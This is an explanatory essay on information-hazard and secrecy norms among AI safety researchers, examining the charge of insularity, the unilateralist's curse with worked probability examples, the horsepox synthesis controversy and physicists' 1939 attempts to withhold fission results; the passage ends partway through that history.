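# Secrecy and information-hazard norms in AI safety, and the charge of insularity

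## What information-hazard norms are and why they attract the charge of insularity

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Standard examples are the genome of a lethal virus and the blueprint of a bomb. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, some researchers apply the idea to their own results. They fear that an insight into how AI systems work could help somebody build a more powerful system before anybody knows how to control it. So they withhold some findings, ask colleagues not to repeat certain ideas, and hold some conversations in private. Defenders call this responsible caution, but critics see a small group that has excused itself from scrutiny, and some compare it to a cult.

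The norms developed in a few overlapping communities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and his writings drew many people into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. LessWrong is a web forum where many alignment researchers publish and argue. Its regulars form the core of the rationalist community, people who want to reason better and act on their conclusions. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members look for the causes where money and effort do the most good, and its donors fund much of AI safety research. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an outlet whose main funder is part of these communities, describes researchers who share funders, buildings, friends and partners. Secrecy rules in the field therefore apply to a group that was already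 close-knit.

### Bostrom's typology

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom catalogued these hazards but proposed no policy, and he did not try to estimate how common such harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

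Most of Nick Bostrom's many types of information hazard, such as film spoilers, have little to do with research secrecy, but a few do. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a virus genome. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all that a capable engineer needs, and so may a demonstration that such a bomb is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a worried expert who points to one of them shortens the search.

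Concealing information can also draw attention to it. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, an educational video script by Liu and Writer, gives an example from 1945, when the Manhattan Project's scientists published a general account of how they had built the atomic bomb. The second public edition left out a few sentences from the first about fission products that hinder further fission, an effect that had nearly kept the American reactors at Hanford from working. Soviet researchers noticed the deletion and inferred that the effect was important.

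### One word for two things

Forum users shortened "information hazard" to "infohazard" and came to use it both for information that endangers people other than the reader and for ideas that harm the reader. LessWrong's page on the term, *Information Hazards*, gives an example of each: a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage, and an idea that causes great mental harm to people.

Yudkowsky objected to the merger in a post titled *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear, such as the ending of a half-read novel. By contrast, reading the smallpox genome would not damage his thinking, but he would much prefer that nobody had it. He wrote that the word had picked up "strange and mystical connotations", which he did not want attached to a more mundane kind of danger. He liked a commenter's suggestion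 of "outfohazard", but his mind kept turning it into "exfohazard". That is now the term for information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if it spreads, though it has only partly caught on. One reader replied that people in biodefence already used "infohazard" in the broad sense. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI safety company, called the older word "underspecified" but kept it.

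This would be a quibble about vocabulary if the two meanings did not call for different justifications. Withholding something that would hurt you is a favour to you. Withholding something that you might use to hurt others is a judgment about whether to trust you. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues in *'Infohazard' is a predominantly conflict-theoretic concept* that people should be suspicious of the favour. She starts from a standard result in decision theory. Let *w* be the state of the world, *a* the action an agent chooses, *u*(*w*, *a*) how well things turn out for her, and *o* some fact she could learn before choosing. Then

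max over *a* of E[*u*(*w*, *a*)] ≤ E over *o* of ( max over *a* of E[*u*(*w*, *a*) | *o*] ).

The left side is the best she can expect if she chooses without the fact, and the right side is what she can expect if she learns it before choosing. The right side is never smaller, because she could always ignore what she learned and act as before. A true fact may still mislead her on a particular occasion, but an ideally rational agent acting alone cannot expect to do worse by learning it.

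Taylor grants that facts can hurt real people, who are not ideal agents. But she argues that an uninformed person cannot easily tell a kind guardian from one who profits from her ignorance. Bostrom's definition does not help her tell them apart, because it leaves open whose harm counts. He notes that, from a criminal's point of view, the police learning his location is an information hazard.

### Default, review and closed spaces

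People who criticize "infohazard culture" often have several practices in mind at once, and the practices have different faults.

When an organization withholds results by default, they stay inside it unless someone decides to release them. Conjecture, for example, initially keeps secret any new technical project that could conceivably make AI systems more powerful. Whoever wants to publish has to justify doing so, and nobody has to say what danger a particular result poses. This saves effort, but it also means there may be no stated reason for anyone to dispute.

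Case-by-case review requires a reason each time information is withheld. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, summarized one such procedure while preparing its own work. The reviewer first asks how "potent" the information is, meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. If it is not very potent, the author goes ahead. If it is potent, the reviewer asks how rare it is, meaning how many others already know it or soon will. When the information is potent but common, secrecy achieves little, and it makes more sense to control what people do with it, as governments do when they outlaw building nuclear weapons. The reviewer considers controlling the information itself only when it is both potent and rare, and even then the author can publish part of it, wait, or show it to a few people first.

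A closed space is a forum, document, chat group or meeting open only to selected people. It may be closed for reasons unrelated to danger, and a group can become insular without keeping any secrets. Transformer quotes an independent researcher, Alex Altair, who finds it much easier to take on people he knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

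### What strangers expect of science

These practices conflict with a common expectation that strangers can test scientific claims. The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave this expectation its classic form in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), where he described four norms of modern science. Organized skepticism requires scientists to scrutinize a claim before they accept it. Communism, as Merton called it, makes findings the common property of the scientific community. The textbook chapter *Mertonian Norms and Counter-Norms* describes secrecy as its antithesis. Universalism requires scientists to judge claims by "preestablished impersonal criteria" (Merton, quoted in Hillmert, 2021, *Normative Structure of Social Science*), regardless of who makes them. The fourth norm is disinterestedness, and Hillmert stresses that Merton meant a feature of the institution, not a virtue of individual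 scientists.

On Merton's view, an AI safety group does not answer its critics by saying that its members are honest and careful. They may well be honest, but Merton's norms exist so that nobody has to rely on their honesty.

Merton described an ideal, and his critics replied with a list of counter-norms. AI safety groups are not alone in falling short of that ideal. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened limits on what their staff could publish from about 2022, as they turned research into products.

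### The charge

The charge of insularity is that a group claims to know something important about a danger to everyone, but insiders decide who may examine that knowledge. If an outsider doubts the group, a member can reply that the reasons are too dangerous to share. The group could therefore be wrong for years without any outsider being able to show it, and quite possibly without any insider noticing.

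Appealing to secrecy is a weak reply to doubters. If members would give that reply whether or not a good reason existed, it is almost no evidence that one does.

*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), written by an insider of the alignment community, makes the fullest case against such norms, while granting that real hazards exist. It argues that a person who claims to hold a dangerous idea looks both clever and responsible, and since nobody sees the idea, nobody can show that it is worthless. Such ideas stay overvalued because "it is impossible to short an infohazard". Access to secrets then confers status, and leaders who cite hidden reasons become "impervious to questioning", which the post links to groupthink and "cultishness". The post reports that ideas described to its author as extremely dangerous often turned out to have been in the published literature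 for years, with mixed results. It names no people or ideas, so readers can't check this either. The mechanism is plausible without the anecdotes, though, and Bostrom had already quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on the same link between secrets and status in government, adding himself that "secrecy breeds corruption".

Secrecy can also alienate a group's allies. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on effective altruists' work against biological threats, describes a sympathetic professor who could not see how anyone expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss its nature.

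Secrecy attracts the word "cult" because the best-known lists of cult characteristics include control of information. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied "thought reform" in Communist China, included "milieu control", the control of communication, among his eight criteria. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, groups cults' methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Taylor describes leaders telling followers that they are not ready for some knowledge, and so withholding the facts that followers would need to judge the leaders. But these lists include much besides secrecy, which cannot by itself show that a group is a cult. Armies hide their plans, security teams hide flaws they have not yet fixed, and firms make employees sign non-disclosure agreements. A commenter on the LessWrong post *some important insights about how to solve alignment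 will be dual use* suggested saying "trade secrets" instead of "exfohazards", so that people who find the idea of exfohazards preposterous would take it seriously.

Comparing AI safety groups to firms makes the groups look a little better than they should. Companies keep secrets from competitors, as Taylor points out, but they rarely tell people that not knowing is good for them. They also have to sell something. When one of Nonlinear's reviewers asked why private companies don't decay as secret government projects allegedly do, another suggested that the need to make a profit keeps them effective, whereas success in government is harder to measure and so needs more scrutiny. A nonprofit that studies a catastrophe that has not happened seems closer to the government project in this respect.

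### The defence

The defence of these norms is that publication cannot be undone, so when nobody is sure how dangerous a result is, waiting has some value because the author can still publish later. Any harm also falls mostly on people who had no say in the decision, so an author who counts only his own risks and rewards will publish too readily. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because when any one of several well-meaning people can publish alone, publication happens more often than it should.

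Real cases support the premises. Liu and Writer report that after someone anonymously posted a simpler way to make fentanyl in the 1990s, illegal laboratories used it to produce far more of the drug, which contributed to the present wave of overdose deaths. *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* asks for the option of withholding the details of pathogens that could kill a great many people, and few critics of secrecy would object to that. Computer security offers a working model, in which a researcher who finds a flaw warns the company and gives it some time to prepare a fix before publishing. The secrecy ends at publication, and until then the claim can be checked by the company, an outsider with every reason to do so.

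Some people in AI safety go much further than occasional withholding and argue for withholding nearly everything. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, holds that basically all ideas about AI are potentially exfohazardous (dangerous if they spread), because far more people, with far more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to align it. But the same imbalance is also a reason to share ideas, since a small, poorly funded field is harmed most when its members can't learn from each other.

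Secrecy can also do damage. Liu and Writer describe how the United States kept a fusion-weapon material code-named FOGBANK so secret that it forgot how to make it. When engineers tried to make it again, they removed an impurity without realizing that the material needed it, and the mistake took years to find. At Chernobyl, nobody had told the operators about design flaws that the Soviet government already knew about. Bostrom adds a subtler harm, which he calls a norm hazard, in which every convenient exception to truthful reporting weakens the habit a little.

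One of the texts that Nonlinear summarize defines the value of a public statement about an extinction risk as the increase in humanity's chance of survival through better preparation, minus the increase in the chance of catastrophe because bad actors hear it too. Both sides could accept this formula, but they disagree about who should estimate the numbers, since under secrecy nobody else can check the estimates. Bostrom suspected that scholars would be biased in favour of their own fields, and saw a case for bringing in outsiders to help decide which knowledge to promote and which to impede.

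### Judging a particular case

Whether the charge or the defence fits a given episode depends on what the group withheld, who decided to withhold it, who could check that decision, and when the secrecy would end, if anyone had considered that. The defence is much stronger for withholding a working method than for withholding the reasons for a decision. It also matters whether the person who decided gained standing or escaped criticism by doing so. One outsider who is free to say no is a better check than fifty colleagues who owe their jobs to that person.

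The hardest questions to answer are whether the feared harm occurred, whether someone else published the same thing anyway, and what was lost in the meantime by staying silent. The record is lopsided because people hear about the secrets that got out but can't count the ones that were kept. Nonlinear's notes make this point about attempts at censorship that backfire.

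## The unilateralist's curse: the argument for agreeing before disclosing

A researcher who finds something dangerous is rarely the only person who could publish it. Her colleagues know about it too, and another laboratory may be close to the same result. Even if all of these people are careful and mean well, the finding may come out when it shouldn't, because any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It is the basis of the main theoretical argument for consulting others before disclosing a dangerous idea.

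One of their examples is an imaginary team working on an HIV vaccine that accidentally creates an airborne form of the virus. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. He had no selfish motive, and his judgment need not be worse than anyone else's on average. His opinion decided the outcome because he was the most optimistic about disclosure and could act on his own.

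The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auction theory. When many bidders estimate the value of something, such as an oil field, the highest bid probably comes from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner tends to overpay.

### The model

Suppose *N* people each decide whether to take some action, such as publishing a finding. The action has a true value *V*, which is positive if it would serve the common good and negative if it would do harm. Each person has only an estimate of *V*, equal to *V* plus an error *d*. The errors are independent of one another and average zero. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero.

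Take a harmful action, so that *V* is negative. A person will wrongly approve of it if her error is big enough to lift her estimate above zero, that is, if *d* > −*V*. Write *F*(*x*) for the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. The chance that a given person makes the mistake is then

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

She refrains with probability 1 − *p*. Since the errors are independent, all *N* people refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The action happens unless everybody refrains, so its probability is

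*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

As *N* grows, *P* climbs towards 1, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make this action look good to anyone. This happens even though nobody in the model is biased. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth, which is why juries and opinion polls can work, but the highest estimate moves further above it. When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether the action is taken.

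### Five people and a harmful finding

The figures in this example are fresh arithmetic on the model, not results from the paper. Let the true value of publishing be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who decides alone publishes 16% of the time. With five people who can each publish, at least one does so 58% of the time, and with ten the figure is 82%. (Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four people. It comes to 49.9%.)

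Now suppose the five share their estimates and publish only if the average is above zero. Their individual errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the probability of a mistake falls to about 1.3%. On these assumptions, the case for agreeing first is very strong.

The assumption of independence does a lot of the work, however. People who learned the subject from the same teachers and read the same forum will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the group's average error is

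(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*.

With five people and a correlation *r* of 0.5, the variance is 0.6, three times what it would be if they were independent. The group now wrongly publishes about 10% of the time. Adding more people with the same correlation hardly helps, because the variance never drops below *r*. Even an unlimited number of them would wrongly publish 8% of the time.

| Who decides about a finding worth −1 | Wrongly published, independent errors | Wrongly published, correlation 0.5 |
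|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 41% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% |
| The average of five estimates | 1.3% | 10% |

Correlation also weakens the curse, from 58% to 41%, because a group that thinks alike is less likely to include someone whose judgment differs from the rest. A like-minded group still gains by conferring, but this cuts its error rate by a factor of only about four, compared with about 45 for an independent group. Five people whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent people, so when a close-knit field reports that everyone it asked agreed, an outsider should give that agreement less weight than the number of people suggests.

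The chance that somebody publishes also depends on how large the harm is compared with people's errors in judging it. If publishing has a true value of −3 and the errors stay the same size, at least one of five people publishes less than 1% of the time, because hardly anybody could mistake so bad a finding for a good one. The figure returns to 58% only if the errors grow with the harm, to a standard deviation of 3. The curse is therefore a problem of findings whose danger people can't judge. That may well describe research on advanced AI, but anyone who invokes the curse about a particular finding still has to show that sensible people would disagree about it.

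### When anyone can veto

Suppose instead that the finding is good, with a true value of +1, and that any of the five can block it. Each wrongly thinks it harmful 16% of the time, so at least one blocks it 58% of the time. If any of them could publish it, all five would stay silent only about once in 10,000 cases. Letting anyone publish almost never loses a good finding but often releases a bad one, while giving each person a veto has the opposite effect.

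Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case, which they call spoiling, and point out that it is the same problem in reverse. In one of their examples, from Norse myth, the god Baldr may return from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses, so he stays. They also mention the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution, though they grant that some vetoes reflect national interest more than any view of the common good.

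Under their principle of conformity, a person who acts out of concern for the common good should reduce her likelihood of taking or blocking an action alone to the level expected to lift the curse. A lone reviewer who wants to suppress a paper that all her colleagues would publish therefore has as much reason to doubt herself as a lone author who wants to publish against all his colleagues' judgment.

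The curse therefore supports making decisions as a group, not secrecy in general. Giving every member a veto is a poor way to make those decisions, unless wrongly releasing a finding would be so much worse than wrongly withholding one that it is worth losing more than half of the good findings to prevent it. People may believe this about AI research, but it is a further claim about the stakes that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

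### Three ways to lift the curse

The most obvious remedy is what Bostrom and colleagues call collective deliberation, in which people share their data and reasoning in the hope of resolving their disagreement. Connor Leahy did something like this in 2019, when he dropped a plan to release his own copy of the language model GPT-2 after discussing it with others. But a researcher who discusses a dangerous finding with colleagues is already disclosing it. She may also not know who else has the same result, and well-informed people can still disagree after hearing all the arguments. In practice she will probably consult people she trusts, who are likely to think as she does.

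A researcher who can't talk to the others who have the same finding can still apply a stricter standard before publishing it. Her choice makes a difference only if none of them publishes, and in that case they presumably judged the finding harmful. She should take that into account even though she hasn't heard from them. Sensible bidders at an auction reason the same way when they bid less than their own estimate of an item's value.

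*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the game theory of the curse, develops this reasoning for people who each receive a signal that an action is good or bad. Suppose there are five of them, good and bad findings are equally common, and each signal is right 75% of the time. If one person has a favourable signal and the other four have unfavourable ones, the odds that the finding is good are 1 to 27, or less than 4%. A person with a favourable signal who assumes the others simply follow their own signals will therefore stay silent.

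But if all five reason this way, nobody publishes even when all five signals are favourable. A working version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives a solution in a footnote, which is for each person to act on a favourable signal only some of the time, and less often in a larger group.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before someone acts on it in the model with continuous estimates. They assume that the true values of possible actions follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four people only on an estimate above 1. By the same arithmetic as before, four people who follow this advice publish the harmful finding 9% of the time instead of 50%. However, they would also fail to publish a good finding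 worth +1 about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen if each acted on any positive estimate.

This remedy appeals to anyone worried about leaks because it requires no disclosure. But the researcher must guess how many other people could publish, how reliable their judgment is, and whether they are holding back too. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can make these calculations in real cases, and they are surely right.

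The remaining approach is deference, in which the researcher keeps her own opinion but follows someone else's decision. Bostrom and colleagues give it the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In their simplest version, which is deliberately silly, the tallest person who could take the action decides, and everyone else accepts the decision. Although height has nothing to do with judgment, this rule cuts the chance of wrongful publication in the worked example from 58% to 16%, because only one person's mistake can lead to publication, rather than any of five people's.

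More plausible versions rely on institutions. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for results that were especially open to misuse. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research. If there is no institution to defer to, the researcher can call for a majority vote, and if a vote is impossible, she can imagine one and abide by the result she expects.

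Deference is hardest for a researcher who disagrees with the group, since she may have to withhold a finding that she sincerely believes would do good, but she can still say so. A group that punishes members for arguing that its policy is wrong goes beyond anything in the paper, and it damages the independent judgment that makes its decisions worth deferring to.

### Who counts as the group

The result of a vote can depend on who gets to vote. The simplest choice is everyone who could take the action, but Bostrom and colleagues raise several problems with this, which they leave unresolved. Some people never learned how to take the action because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea, so excluding them biases the vote towards those in favour. Millions of people may bear the consequences without having any say. And a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the result perhaps shouldn't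 get a vote.

The 2013 version adds a difficulty that is central to the charge of insularity. Outsiders can't judge whether to release a piece of dangerous knowledge without learning what it is, and telling them would amount to releasing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts could instead imagine what outsiders would vote for if they knew. That is better than ignoring outsiders, but the insiders would conduct the imagined vote themselves, so it could reflect only considerations they had already thought of.

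A group can often get partly around this by describing the kind of result it has, how much effort the result would save a malicious user and why it thinks so, without giving the details. It can also show the full result to one or two qualified people outside its circle, since by the arithmetic above, one independent critic may add more than several more people inside it.

Agreement within a group also does little to prevent disclosure if outsiders can publish the same thing. In 1939 the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results on nuclear fission, despite what his colleagues abroad had agreed. The relevant *N* includes rivals and strangers, who may be the most likely to publish.

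### Shared aims and irreversible choices

The model assumes that everybody wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the curse argues that this assumption fails in many of the famous cases. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, and most of the officials who could have leaked them had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed. The commenter thinks the argument for agreeing before disclosing is stronger inside effective altruism, because a similar view of the common good attracted most members.

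That seems right, but whatever draws people with the same values together is likely to give them similar beliefs too, so groups that meet the premise about shared aims tend to fail the premise about independent errors. Another commenter on the same post imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some question from one guru. By a simple count, anyone who disagrees with the guru is a unilateralist, even though 90% of the votes reflect one person's judgment. The commenter recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is good advice, but it is hard to follow in a field where the people whose judgment you are questioning may also decide whether to fund you.

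Even sincere agreement about aims can strengthen a harmful group. The 2013 paper describes a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if they act on impulse, because one of them may then leave. If they believed they were serving the common good, the principle of conformity would help them stay together.

Bostrom and colleagues say that irreversibility makes the unilateralist's curse more severe, but they find a milder version wherever people waste effort undoing one another's decisions. The more important question is whether silence can be undone. An author who withholds a paper can usually publish it a year later, but the delay may have done damage by then.

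*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2013 case in which researchers believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralize. A journal let them publish without the genetic sequence, because a malicious reader might have used it to make the toxin. Withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the original papers claimed and that existing antitoxins did work against it. The researchers had acted responsibly given their own estimate of the danger, but their caution made that estimate harder to correct.

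### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the Pentagon Papers, he would presumably not have leaked them. They reply that an electorate that included the public might have voted for the leak. In the 2013 version, they also admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, an implication they called "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 version omits Galileo's case.

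"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several explanations for why acting alone seems to have turned out well in the past. People may remember the unilateralists who were right and forget the larger number who were wrong. Or past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right level of deference. The 2013 version adds that society may simply have been lucky, because it in effect made one very large bet on science and innovation that paid off.

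These explanations lead to different advice. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was correcting for too much conformity, and people still conform too much, then removing it would make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the pressure to conform has weakened, at least in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and being first.

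Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, disagrees. He writes that people on LessWrong tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. He thinks many things already hold back individual initiative, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits, withheld funding and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. He argues that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm, and that those who want to stop an action should point to a specific harm. His examples of beneficial unilateralists include Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman.

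A list of heroes is weak evidence because it leaves out everyone who acted alone and did harm, such as the paper's own example of Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 for "a touch of home". The model also doesn't apply to Schindler and Tubman, because their opponents did not share their aims. Decisions to stay silent are missing from the record too. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of scientists who got a surprising and possibly hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing, but nobody can say how many of those decisions were right.

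Hornbein's point about existing pressures is harder to answer. Freitas-Groff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, had already suggested that people may instinctively conform about the right amount, in which case a deliberate principle would make them conform too much. He adds that nobody knows what the right amount is. The answer probably differs between communities. An academic biologist advances her career by publishing first, so some pressure to hold back is useful to her. A young alignment researcher whose employer, funder and friends all value discretion already has reasons to keep quiet, and a principle of conformity might make him more cautious than he needs to be.

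Hornbein makes an exception for areas like weapons technology, but says that people already understand the dangers there and that altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. These points are less reassuring for AI, where well-informed people disagree about which results are dangerous.

### Where the curse matters most

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) takes a middle position. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher whose earlier work on the curse the paper cites, says that the argument "has the advantage of being true" but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions already catch the mistakes. A chemist whose software flags a promising malaria drug as possibly unsafe should still pass it on, since later trials exist to find side effects. An entrepreneur whose idea most people think worthless is probably wrong, but a market economy benefits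 when such people try. He thinks even geoengineering, the standard example of something one country could do alone, would run into long international negotiations first.

Armstrong takes the curse seriously in areas that lack such protection. He names disasters that are very unlikely but extremely harmful, activities that governments regulate badly, and new technologies that they haven't begun to regulate. Estimates of rare disasters rest more on theory than on data, so experts disagree widely, and the curse does the most damage when they do. He wrote that future AI belongs in all of these categories, but he explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

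His test is more useful than a general rule for or against conformity because it depends on what would happen after a mistaken release. An author can rely more on her own judgment if a company can withdraw a flawed product or a regulator can ban it. The test also implies that an AI safety group's reason for private caution should weaken as outside institutions become able to catch its errors. A group that took the argument seriously would want such institutions and help build them.

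### A hard case: the horsepox synthesis

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected. A worldwide vaccination campaign had wiped it out by 1980, and officially the virus now exists only in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta built horsepox, a related virus that doesn't cause disease in humans. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), their team ordered gene fragments by mail from a DNA synthesis company, stitched them together into the full genome, and showed that the resulting virus could infect cells and reproduce. The worry was that somebody could use a similar method to make smallpox without stealing it from a laboratory.

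Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016. Tonix, a drug company, announced it in a press release in March 2017, and *Science* brought the story to a wide audience that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He worried about cases where one scientist out of a hundred goes ahead with work that ought to be left alone. The Browser's digest *Horsepox, Paranoia, Nathan Myhrvold, Opiates, Deer* quotes his central point, that such decisions are "left to the most optimistic outlier". *It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people decide in these situations, uses the same example and points out that other researchers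 might have refrained for biosecurity reasons.

The case fits the structure of the model, since one team was enough to do the experiment and one journal was enough to publish it, however many others would have declined. The two rejections seem to fit it too, but journals turn papers down for many reasons, and a rejection doesn't show that the editors thought the work too dangerous.

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone involved cares only about the common good, which fits the horsepox case less well. Michigan Public (2018) reports that Seth Lederman, a pharmaceutical executive, wanted horsepox because it might lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Such a vaccine would benefit the public, but it could also be sold. A firm with money at stake may go ahead even after a group of altruists has agreed to wait.

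Publication was a mistake only if it did more harm than good, and that is also unclear. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that it lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify the risk. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* gives a less alarming assessment. It finds that the information would help highly experienced people who intended harm, but that they would still need considerable skill, time and money, partly because smallpox is less similar to horsepox than horsepox is to the vaccine virus for which scientists first developed the tools. Replying to critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) wrote that the work shows that "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". Critics can treat that statement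 as an admission of the danger, though supporters can reply that governments needed the warning.

So the outcome of a vote would have depended on who was voting. Virologists who work with poxviruses might have approved the paper, while biosecurity specialists might have stopped it. Because the members of each group shared an outlook, their agreement would have been less informative than it looked, and consulting more people from either group would not have settled the matter.

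The public argument also had a downside. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, calls the episode an information hazard partly because the press coverage spelled out what the published methods could do. In Bostrom's terms, the critics' warnings were an attention hazard. If the critics had objected only in private, nobody outside would have known about the dispute.

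Esvelt proposes that experts review risky experiments while they are still plans, and Lewis and colleagues also recommend deciding how to handle hazardous information before the work starts. Inglesby asked for stronger oversight and for more transparency about experiments that could increase the risk of a pandemic. Even a plan can give somebody ideas, but at that stage there is usually no method to leak, so the researchers can consult people well outside their own circle, and anyone who objects can still stop the experiment.

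## Fission research, 1939–1940: physicists who agreed not to publish

In 1939 a handful of physicists tried to persuade every laboratory outside the dictatorships to agree not to publish on uranium, but the effort failed that spring. A year later they succeeded in the United States, through a committee that read papers before journals printed them. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the story from the participants' letters and interviews with them.

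### The number that mattered

When a neutron, one of the particles in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two and release energy. Chemists in Berlin discovered this process, called fission, in December 1938. A single fission releases far too little energy to be useful, but if it also releases neutrons, they can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction.

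Let *ν* be the average number of neutrons that each fission releases, and *q* the fraction of them that split another nucleus instead of escaping or disappearing into some other material. Each fission then causes

*k* = *νq*

further fissions, and after *n* generations one fission has become *k*^*n*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, the eightieth generation alone contains about 10^24 fissions, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

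By January 1939 physicists everywhere knew about fission, but nobody knew *ν*, the average number of neutrons each fission released. If it were 2, half of all the neutrons would have to cause another fission to keep the reaction going, which looked barely achievable. If it were 3.5, 29% would be enough. Measuring it was hard, because experimenters had to use a large number of neutrons to cause a few fissions and then pick out the few new neutrons among them. An agreement to keep quiet was at least conceivable because, according to Weart, only two groups were then attempting this kind of experiment, one at Columbia University in New York and one in Paris.

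### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted money. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that people at the time saw Szilard, "perhaps accurately", as a kind of crank. Szilard turned out to be right about the danger, but he had not yet given his colleagues good reason to believe him.

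The discovery of fission gave Szilard, by now in New York, a reason to seek secrecy. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought unlikely, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

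On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris group. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he might send a cable later if the Americans agreed to hold back their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, and mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

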